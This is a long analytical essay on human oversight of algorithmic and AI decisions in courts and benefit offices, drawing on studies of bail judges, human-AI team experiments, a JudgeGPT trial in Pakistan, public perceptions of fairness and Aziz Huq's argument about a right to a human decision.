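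An earlier working-paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* gives part of the explanation. Judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. These overrides were poor predictions, but a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence because he is less to blame, and the score measures only risk. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that the judges had other aims. The judges may therefore have added considerations that the tool left out, and in doing so cancelled some of the benefits the state expected from using it. Counting errors can't settle whether that was good, because the judges and the tool's designers would disagree about which sentences were errors.

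Bail decisions offer a cleaner test because they depend more on prediction. They are still hard to evaluate, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops statistical methods to deal with this problem and applies them to pretrial decisions in an American city. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

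The result is evidence against requiring review by just any human, but it also shows that some people can improve on an algorithm's decisions. A court that could identify those judges in advance might let only them override it. But a legal right to human intervention gives the defendant whichever judge is on duty, and in this city that judge would probably have made the decision worse by intervening.

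*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines whether judges review recommendations more carefully when they have to answer to the public, by studying judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. Public scrutiny affected how often the judges followed the algorithm, but there is no sign that it helped them use it better.

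### People and AI together

Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments outside government. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

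Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was similar in tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), which resemble a decision to grant or refuse a benefit. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply fairly directly to human review.

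The outcome depended mostly on which of the two was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
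| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

For every 100 bird images, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. For every 100 hotel reviews, they introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, a reviewer helps most on tasks she would have done better than the machine, and those are the tasks for which an office has the least reason to use the machine.

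These experiments mostly predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments involving generative AI, extracts their results and updates the pooled estimates. In its October 2026 run, which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The estimates are too uncertain, and the tasks too different, to conclude that this shortfall has grown since the earlier analysis. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

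A better model can make a person and a model together more accurate while widening the gap between the combination and the model alone. In the arithmetic example, the caseworker got 76 claims right when the model got 80 right, and about 83 when it got 95 right. The 2024 analysis doesn't support the inference Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw from it in *Humanwashing*, that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Where the AI was better than people, combinations did worse than the AI but considerably better than people alone.

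Experiments may also underestimate what an official can do, because their participants usually judge the same material as the AI. A caseworker can telephone the applicant and learn something that isn't in the file, and the pooled results don't show how much that would help.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model among judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a searchable collection of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups:

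- 1,197 judges received access to JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it.
- 180 judges received access and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges, the control group, took the general course but received no access.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. It covered research, summaries and drafting, and included repeated instructions to check the model's claims against the sources. Judges who received it logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the control group. For judges who had access but took only the general course, the increases over the control group were about 10 logins and 25 prompts.

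Districts with more judges in the targeted-training group also resolved more cases. An increase from no such judges to the median share, around 20% of a district's judges, was associated with about 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate fell by less than 1%, and the researchers treat even that decline as uncertain.

They also found little evidence that the quality of written opinions declined, as measured by length, readability and the number of legal arguments. A language model compared opinions that each judge had written before and after the training period. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Its ratings matched those of two experienced Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

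None of these measures shows whether the judges decided more cases correctly. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they may take years to appear. The estimate for resolved cases is also less reliable than the rest of the experiment, because the lottery assigned individual judges but the court records cover whole districts. A district's share of trained judges may partly reflect how many of its judges had volunteered. The researchers found that districts with higher and lower shares had been similar beforehand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

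The trial also didn't test mandatory review, because in most cases judges weren't given a proposed decision to approve or reject. Nearly 60% of their prompts asked for explanations of law, procedure or legal concepts, and about a fifth asked the model to write or edit something whose content the judge had already settled. This is closer to dividing the work with the model than to checking the model's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, though they caution that the association may not be causal.

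In the remaining fifth of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for more substantive help, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from them. A judge who adopts such an answer is in much the same position as the caseworker with the classifier's recommendation. After targeted training, judges used the model more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent things. The trial doesn't show whether training also helped them find the model's errors.

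### The human as cover

Green also objects that a review requirement can make an algorithm seem safe without improving it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. The county answered concerns about the tool partly by stressing that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to investigate. The company behind COMPAS similarly acknowledged that its scores could be wrong and said that staff should be encouraged to override them where appropriate. If such a tool makes a mistake, the vendor and the agency can blame an employee for not correcting it.

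Wilson and colleagues describe this use of the phrase "human in the loop" as "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Their opinion paper doesn't measure how common the practice is.

This objection depends heavily on Green's claim that people can't supervise algorithms. If the supervisors in Allegheny County catch most of the tool's errors, the county is right to mention their role. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found staff there overrode many errors. The assurance may therefore be justified in some offices but not others, even though all of them would satisfy a statute that requires only a human.

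Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. An untrustworthy algorithm would fail this test no matter how many people supervised it.

### Nine roles for a reviewer

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that regulators may have in mind. In the benefit office, they might look like this:

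| Role | What the caseworker might do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Change refusals that are mistaken, biased or unsuited to an unusual situation |
| Resilience | Stop the system in an emergency and keep payments going |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Hear the applicant in person, out of respect for her |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision if it is wrong |
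| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that the office has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process so that thousands of refusals don't go out at once |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would otherwise eliminate |
| Interface | Help the applicant deal with the system |

The bail study and the pooled experiments mainly test the corrective role. A caseworker who lowers the number of right answers from 80 to 76 has failed in that role, but she might still treat applicants with respect or give them better reasons. A person can't fill every role under the same working conditions. A caseworker who approves a refusal in twenty seconds can take the blame for it, and her signature shows that the office involved a human, but she barely slows the process and has no time to hear the applicant. A law that requires only "human intervention" lets the office choose whichever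 role takes the least work.

Crootof and colleagues warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to do what an algorithm does badly, assuming that their strengths will combine. The combination creates problems of its own. In a passage that Solove and Matsumi quote, Crootof and colleagues say that human slowness can hold up a fast algorithm, human bias can undermine its consistency, and its speed and inflexibility can prevent people from considering the context. They want regulators to decide what the human is for and then regulate the whole system, as regulators do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

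Solove and Matsumi go further and argue that human and machine decision-making are "not readily compatible". In their view, algorithms rely on what can be counted, while decisions about people also need emotion and moral judgment. A score draws attention to the countable part of the decision. In sentencing, for example, an accurate prediction of reoffending can distract a judge from asking how much that risk should matter. An official may also have to give a long justification for departing from the score but none for following it.

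This is a persuasive description of a judge with a risk score and the caseworker with "0.50, refuse" on her screen, but it is less convincing as a general claim. People and AI combined well in the bird experiment, and a tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. A language model can also read the applicant's letter, so its decision need not be limited to what can be counted.

But language models can also make the reviewer's job harder, because she may not know what the model has already taken into account. The caseworker knows that the classifier uses only nights away, so she knows she can add the mother's illness. A language model may already have factored the illness in. If she gives it extra weight, she could be counting it twice, and if she leaves it alone, it may never be properly considered.

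### Conditions for useful review

Defenders of human review reply that many failures come from badly designed jobs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires some of the same things. A caseworker who can reject a decision but has only twenty seconds to review it has the power but probably not the knowledge. If the work is so dull that any normal person would stop paying attention, she lacks the necessary control over her own actions, even if her intentions are good.

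Authority alone is not enough, since the bail judges already had it. The evidence on training and explanations is mixed. Training greatly changed how judges in Pakistan used a model, but Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

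Time matters partly because it affects how a reviewer works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check a language model's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistakes the model tended to make. The workshops were small and studied the participants' experiences and needs, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

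The evidence is better for changing which cases people see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the machine's decision stands, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. In certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person's choice was restricted this way.

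In the benefit office, a set that contained both "grant" and "refuse" would indicate uncertainty, and the file would go to a caseworker without a recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a single answer for 70 of the 100 claims and gets 63 of them right. It would get only 17 of the other 30 right, for its usual total of 80. If the caseworker decides those 30 herself, with time to make telephone calls, and gets 22 right, the total rises to 85. Her accuracy on those claims is 73%, below the model's overall 80%, but she improves the result because she decides only the claims that the model handles badly.

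This arrangement conflicts with a strict human-in-the-loop requirement, because nobody reviews the other 70 claims. The model gets seven of them wrong. If the law made the caseworker review all 70 as well, she would have less time for the 30 doubtful ones. She would also have to choose her overrides well to do more good than harm, because nine in ten of the model's confident answers are already right.

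An office can find out whether its reviewers help by asking experienced officials to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendation or the caseworker's answer. It can then compare the decisions and count the errors the caseworker corrected and the errors she introduced. The benefit office's log records only that she took twenty seconds, so it can't show whether her review helped.

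## What people say about being judged by a person or a machine

An applicant may want a person to decide her claim even if that makes the result no more accurate. Researchers usually study such preferences with vignette experiments. They write a short story about a decision, vary one detail, such as whether a judge or an algorithm made it, and have a random group of people rate each version. Since the groups differ only by chance, a clear difference in their average ratings can be attributed to the detail that varied.

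### The size of the gap

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on Americans. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories, in which an arbitrator refused a man a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a drugs charge, or a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, described in both cases as highly competent. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the decider's procedure was fair. The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.578 points.

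The difference is consistent but modest. In the larger experiment, the judge's average rating was about 4.8, and the algorithm's was about 4.2, still slightly on the fair side of the midpoint. Individual ratings varied so much that a randomly chosen rating of the judge would be higher than one of the algorithm only about six times in ten, with ties split evenly. The type of case mattered more than the decider. In the first experiment, an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter scored about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused a refund scored about 3.6.

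### Mechanical and human tasks

People may object to machines only for certain tasks. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, tested this in September 2016 with 228 Americans recruited online. Each read about a decision at work by a manager or an algorithm. Two of the decisions were meant to need "mechanical" skills and two "human" ones, and a pilot survey confirmed that people saw them this way. Participants rated how fair the decision was for the worker, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair):

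| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance task in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a café worker in at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker from recordings | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Lee had expected people to consider algorithms fairer for the human tasks, because algorithms would be less biased, but people considered them less fair. Lee found no significant difference for the mechanical tasks, but each version had only about 28 readers, enough to detect a gap of 2.7 points but not one of 0.3. The results therefore don't show that people are indifferent to who does mechanical work.

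*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in courts. Trust in algorithmic judges was lower in emotionally complex cases than in technically complex or simple ones. The 1,822 participants across two experiments acknowledged that algorithms were cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and said they would be more willing to go to court if the judge was human.

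In the John Smith experiments, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. This order fits Lee's results, but the differences between the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence weakly suggests that applicants to the benefit office would mind a machine less when it checks their income than when it decides whether a flat is still a "main home".

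### The complaints behind the ratings

Participants in Lee's experiment also explained their ratings. They often called a manager's decision fair because deciding was the manager's job, and an algorithm's decision fair because the algorithm was unbiased or efficient. Those who objected to the hiring algorithm thought it lacked intuition or would only search for keywords. One wrote that an applicant "could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases".

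That complaint applies more to a program that counts keywords than to a language model that reads the whole application. Lee told participants that algorithms are "processes or sets of rules" that a computer follows, so they were mostly rating something like the hand-coded program in the benefit office. But some objections would remain no matter how well the machine read the application. One participant thought a human should judge the applicant rather than "science or mathematics", and Lee reports that people found evaluation by a machine dehumanising.

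*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. The experiments identified similar concerns, including arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The benefit applicant could make the complaint in the title about her score of 0.50, which describes what officials usually did with people who were away four nights a week. But the complaint about generalisation also applies to a caseworker who assumes that anyone away most nights has moved out. The complaint about indignity may apply only to machines, and it is harder to answer with a better model.

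Chen and colleagues tried to measure which concerns produced the gap in the bail experiment. They asked participants how often the decider was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They then estimated how much of the gap each belief explained:

| Belief | Share of the gap |
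|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

If this is right, most of the explained gap comes from doubts about the quality of the machine's work, and those could fade if machines proved more accurate. But the analysis requires strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. People who already dislike the idea of a robot judge may rate it as inaccurate for that reason, much as students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment who disliked a cold teacher then found fault with his accent. Some participants apparently did not believe the story they had read, which said the algorithm could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy".

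### Hearings and reasons as substitutes

Half of the John Smith stories included a hearing. When the decider was an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Half of the stories said that the decider's reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points, and the flowchart raised them by 0.295. The total, 0.582, is almost exactly the size of the gap between ratings of the judge and the algorithm. People therefore rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a judge with neither.

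Hearings and clear explanations can offset the lower ratings people give to machine judges, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But these features raised the ratings of human judges about as much, so people still preferred the human when the procedures were equal. Offsetting matters to an office whose caseworkers have no time for hearings or clear explanations.

Giving reasons specific to the individual case may narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions, even when the human decisions come with such reasons too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about three official decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. The letter either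 carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some gave no reason, some said only that the office had followed the "applicable regulations", and some described the general criteria. Others added that the centres the mother had chosen had no places, or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

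The gap between human and automated decisions was more than 0.47 points in each of the first three versions. It fell to 0.17 when the letter included the cause of the refusal and to 0.21 when it included what would have changed the result. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance in the asylum and university cases, but it persisted for daycare. An automated refusal with an individual reason also scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed refusal with no reason, so an explanation may matter more to many people than a signature.

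The phrasing of the explanation seems to matter less. Henning and Langenbach found no overall difference between the two kinds of individual reason. Binns and colleagues found that explanation styles mattered mainly to people who saw several and could compare them, but a benefit applicant normally receives only one letter.

### A person who barely looks

A human in the loop is the substitute legislators choose most often, and it appears to satisfy people easily. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. The decision about a sentence, bail or an arbitration claim came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to an NJB seminar announcement of the same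 title.

Human review eliminated the gap, even when the human did very little. This suggests that the caseworker who approves a refusal in twenty seconds would reassure the public as much as one who studied the file, although the Amsterdam court would probably not count the quick approval as a human decision. The finding supports the worry about "humanwashing".

Participants may not have considered what a brief review can achieve. Or they may care more about a human having authority over the result than about how much effort the human makes, which would fit the remarks in Lee's experiment that decisions are the manager's job. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. An earlier study by Ric Simmons, which *Having Your Day in Robot Court* cites, found people sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms, so public acceptance of hybrid decisions may also depend on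 the case or the wording.

### Attitudes since language models

Lee's participants answered six years before ChatGPT appeared, and John Smith's work on judges also predates it. Familiarity with language models could since have made people more comfortable with machine decisions, or more aware of the mistakes machines make. Later experiments still find a gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges, but saw hybrid decisions much as they saw human ones.

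Henning and Langenbach had reported their results by May 2024, so the answers are older than the journal version's 2026 date, as listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, might suggest. Their overall gap of about 0.42 points is slightly smaller than the American ones from 2020 and 2021, but they studied another country and different decisions, and used a different measure of fairness. To find out whether attitudes have changed, researchers would have to put the same stories to similar samples several years apart.

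### What people choose for themselves

Most of these participants judged a stranger's case and didn't experience the decision themselves. Lee wrote the stories in the third person so that people would answer more honestly. Participants also gave up nothing by preferring a human, whereas a real applicant might have to choose between an automated answer today and a caseworker's answer in six weeks.

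A laboratory game played for money came closer to a real choice. Groups of five played 20 rounds. In each, four players received 200 points, worth €7.40, and decided how much to pay into a shared project. Anyone who paid in less than the full amount received a penalty and could choose whether a computer or the fifth player would impose it. When the size of the penalty was uncertain, players who had paid in far less than the full amount preferred the computer. They may have expected a person to be harsher or not wanted a person to judge them.

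Players generally rated the human and the computer as similarly fair, but they rated a human who chose the milder of two possible penalties as fairer than a computer that reached the same penalty by chance. This suggests people value mercy when they know somebody chose it. But someone who has shortchanged a group in a game is in a different position from someone who needs a benefit, and preferring whichever decider seems more lenient is not a judgment about fairness.

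Other research on preferences is mixed. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. But their own participants rated automated university admissions decisions as less fair than human ones unless the decision letter gave a reason specific to the applicant.

Earlier research links perceived fairness to compliance with the law, so Chen and colleagues warn that people may be less willing to obey decisions they consider unfair. Their own experiments measured ratings, not compliance, so it is unclear whether a difference of half a point would change anyone's behaviour, for example by leading them to ignore a court order.

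### Preference as evidence

These experiments show that many people care whether a human or a machine makes a decision. Their preference for a human is usually moderate, may be stronger for tasks that seem to need human skill, and often weakens when they get a hearing, a reason specific to their case or a human reviewer.

Participants' ratings can't show that human decisions are better, and they are poor evidence of how well an office decides. Participants preferred the human even when the story described the machine as highly accurate, and they rated a very brief review as highly as a careful one. In Germany, telling applicants that an official had followed the "applicable regulations" explained nothing, yet it raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 points compared with giving no reason.

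A preference for human judges also does not settle what the law should require. If most people trusted only judges of their own religion, a legislature would not have to provide them. Preferring a human is less objectionable, and its effect on trust in courts is a legitimate concern, but turning the preference into a right requires a further reason, such as an argument from participation or dignity. The preference also may not justify the particular requirement a legislature has in mind. If people mainly want an explanation, a law that gives them a human reviewer who does not explain the decision fails to meet that want.

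Averages can also hide disagreement between groups. In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. A legislature that relied on the average could conclude that human review had resolved concerns about fairness, when some of the public still considered the decision less fair.

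## Whether the differences justify a right to a human decision

If a preference is not enough, defenders of a right to a human decision have to show that people are owed one, or that it protects something else they are owed. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none supports a general right. He wrote before language models could read a file and draft a ruling, so some of his premises now need revising.

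### Huq's case against the right

Huq starts with a case that seems to support the right. When Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check that gathered data from the web wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

He then asks what a purely machine decision could be. People choose a model's design, training data and goal, and maintain it afterwards, so every decision has some human involvement. The right therefore has to be about timing, in that it requires a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone. In the benefit office, a caseworker who reconsidered the refusal would satisfy it, but the programmer who chose the four-night rule would not. Defenders of the right have to explain why the later judgment matters more than the earlier one.

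Huq accepts that people and machines differ in architecture, error and capacity. Learned models optimise a mathematical function and resemble the brain only loosely. People are prone to bias and noise, and flawed data can cause models to make errors, but models often predict more accurately. Models can also find patterns among far more variables than a person could consider. Huq doubts that this difference in capacity has much to do with rights, since cars are also faster than people and calculators are better at arithmetic. He questions whether machines are more opaque than people at all, because nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, while investigators can at least test a model by changing its inputs.

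Huq first rejects accuracy as a ground for a right to a human decision. American constitutional law requires a procedure to keep the overall risk of error acceptably low, not to decide every case correctly. By that standard, a general right to a human decision would make sense only if people made fewer mistakes than machines. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that a model could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt anyone can predict violence by individuals. Errors may also fall unequally on different racial groups, but replacing the model with people who make more errors would not fix that.

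The second ground is the applicant's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Taylor had information that the machine lacked, and a person could have listened to her. Huq replies that reviewers also overturn correct decisions. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places nearly doubled, though more variation is not the same as more error, as Huq partly concedes. He also argues that people with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and that a reviewer can't easily tell an honest applicant like Taylor from a dishonest one. If the model ignores a relevant fact, he would rather add that fact for everyone than have a caseworker correct the decisions about the few who complain.

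Part of this argument would also count against appeals from human decisions. Wealthier people are more likely to bring those too, yet few people conclude that tribunals should close. Huq adds that new reasons are irrelevant when the law lists in advance which facts count. That is true of the income limit but much less true of "main home", where the applicant's explanation may decide the case. He replies that officials who apply a standard to thousands of cases gradually turn it into predictable rules, but the Totnes ruling shows a tribunal going wrong by doing this.

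The third ground is that the state owes people reasoned and individual treatment. Huq points out that public bodies often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also argues that an automated decision has reasons, which its designers supplied in advance. This argument, like the Italian court's, fits hand-coded programs better than classifiers.

On individual treatment, he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the actual colour, while the absent owner, who knows only the 90% figure, would believe "blue" whatever the screen showed. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's deters badly, because their conduct doesn't affect whether they are punished. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's, and that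 most government models predict rather than assign blame.

That answer seems too quick. If the office judges an applicant only by her nights away, she has a complaint of her own, because her reasons could not have changed the outcome. But this complaint, like the one about "data shadows", applies to any human or machine that ignores her reasons.

The last ground concerns harm to society. A human decision can slow the use of dangerous powers, such as drones that kill without an operator. It can also guard against excessive trust in machines, limit the power of whoever holds the data, and let the law develop as new cases arise. Huq grants that these aims may justify requiring a person in particular settings. He denies they support an individual right, because scattered people under pressure from a government or a large company may never invoke such a right and are a poor check on either.

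### Premises that language models have changed

Huq limited his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers, that depend on a factual prediction, and for which plenty of past data exist. It did not cover complex trials. He saw no sign that a machine could answer ethical or other normative questions, then or at "any time in the foreseeable future".

That premise is now doubtful. An office can ask a language model whether nursing a parent is a good enough reason to be away from home, and the model will produce an answer with reasons. In the experiments on rules and purposes, models' judgments closely tracked people's. None of this shows that models answer normative questions well. Coan and Surden tested two models, and both reversed their constitutional rulings every time they received a counterargument. But Huq claimed that machines could not do this kind of work at all, and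 whether they do it well enough is a question of degree.

He also assumed that designers must fully specify a model's goal, and that the model needs many past decisions of the same kind. Both are true of a classifier, but a language model can interpret the words "main home" without a further definition and apply a benefit rule that came into force yesterday, although the office would have no past files to test the model on.

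These changes help Huq in one respect, because a model that reads letters is harder to accuse of ignoring the individual. But he rejected every reason of principle for a general right to a human decision, and kept machines out of difficult trials because of limits that these changes remove. If models can do the work, his argument extends to criminal trials, unless one of the local reasons he left open is strong enough to prevent that.

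### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Where machines are suitable deciders, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses the term loosely to mean a decision by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work.

In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of all the people to whom it gives a score of 0.8, about 80% turn out to have the predicted characteristic. Suppose the benefit office has a model that estimates the probability that a tenant has moved out, and inspectors later visit 200 tenants. The numbers are invented:

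| Tenants | Score | Number | Had moved out | Still lived there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Under 30 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 and over | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 30 and over | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both age groups. If only half of the tenants it scored at 0.8 had moved out, it would have been overconfident, and the office would have had to correct the scores or raise its threshold.

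Even a calibrated model can wrongly flag one group more often than another. If the office stops paying everyone who scores 0.8, it wrongly cuts off 10 of the 50 younger tenants who still live in their flats (20%) but only 4 of the 68 older ones (6%). The gap arises because more of the younger tenants had moved out, so more of them received high scores. Huq acknowledges that when groups differ in this way, no model can equalise every common measure of error at once. Someone has to decide, as a question of fairness, which measure matters.

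The ten younger tenants might also all be nursing a parent. The model would then be calibrated for people under 30 but wrong about every high-scoring carer in that group. A right to calibration therefore has to specify the groups for which the scores must be accurate. It must also require more than calibration, since a model that gave all 200 tenants a score of 0.41 would pass the test without distinguishing between any of them.

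The inspectors in the example could establish who had moved out. If the office asks instead whether a flat is still someone's "main home", it can compare the scores only with officials' opinions. The classifier described earlier could match past grants perfectly and reproduce every mistake the officials made.

It is also unclear what Huq's right would do for Catherine Taylor. He says that an error alone does not show that the state wronged her, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent. He thinks the proper question is whether the system was flawed. But a person who meets the conditions of a benefit is legally entitled to it, and a convicted person can appeal. Even an excellent system will make mistakes, and people it wrongly refuses need a way to get their money. Correcting a mistake need not involve much human judgment. If the background check confused Taylor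 with someone else, a machine might correct the record by comparing two dates of birth.

### Four defences and an official with a manual

Some defenders of the right to a human decision make arguments that do not depend on how well machines perform. One way to test these arguments is to apply them to a human official who has no more discretion than a program. Suppose the benefit office's manual requires her, without exception, to refuse anyone who sleeps elsewhere at least four nights a week. She gives the same answers as the hand-coded program. A defender must either identify something valuable that the applicant gets from her and not from the program, or accept that her decision is objectionable too.

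The first argument, from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), is that equality requires judges to be able to change places with the people they judge, which a machine cannot do because it could never be put on trial. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes this value as independent of outcomes, so no gain in accuracy would satisfy it. The ability to change places is a difference in kind, like the caseworker's having a mother who may fall ill.

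The official with the manual passes this test, because she might need the benefit herself one day. But if she may not act on any sympathy or insight this gives her, it is hard to see what the applicant gains. Role reversal might matter because it restrains people who have a choice. In that case, the people who wrote the rule should be subject to it, and they can be just as subject to it when a program applies it. Role reversal might instead matter as a symbol that equals govern one another, but a clerk's signature would be enough to provide that symbol.

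Human officials also often decide cases they could never face. A citizen who orders a deportation, for example, is at no risk of being deported from her own country. The argument is most persuasive for criminal punishment, where judges and jurors have real discretion and live under the same criminal law as the defendant. It gives much weaker support to a right to a human decision on every loan and benefit.

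A second argument is that every decision needs someone who can answer for it. An applicant should be able to demand an explanation from a person who can feel shame, lose her job or face a court, and a model can do none of these things. But if the official applied the manual correctly, it would be unfair to blame her for the result. The manager who wrote the four-night rule should answer for it, whether an official applies it or a programmer turns it into code.

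Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is learned, because nobody chose its weights. But somebody still decided to use the model, how to test it and where to set the threshold. A law could make a named official answer for the system's decisions without requiring her to approve each one. That would be fairer than blaming a reviewer who has twenty seconds per file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The argument for a human decision is stronger where the law gives the decider discretion, because the decider then uses public power in each case to make a choice that no manual has settled.

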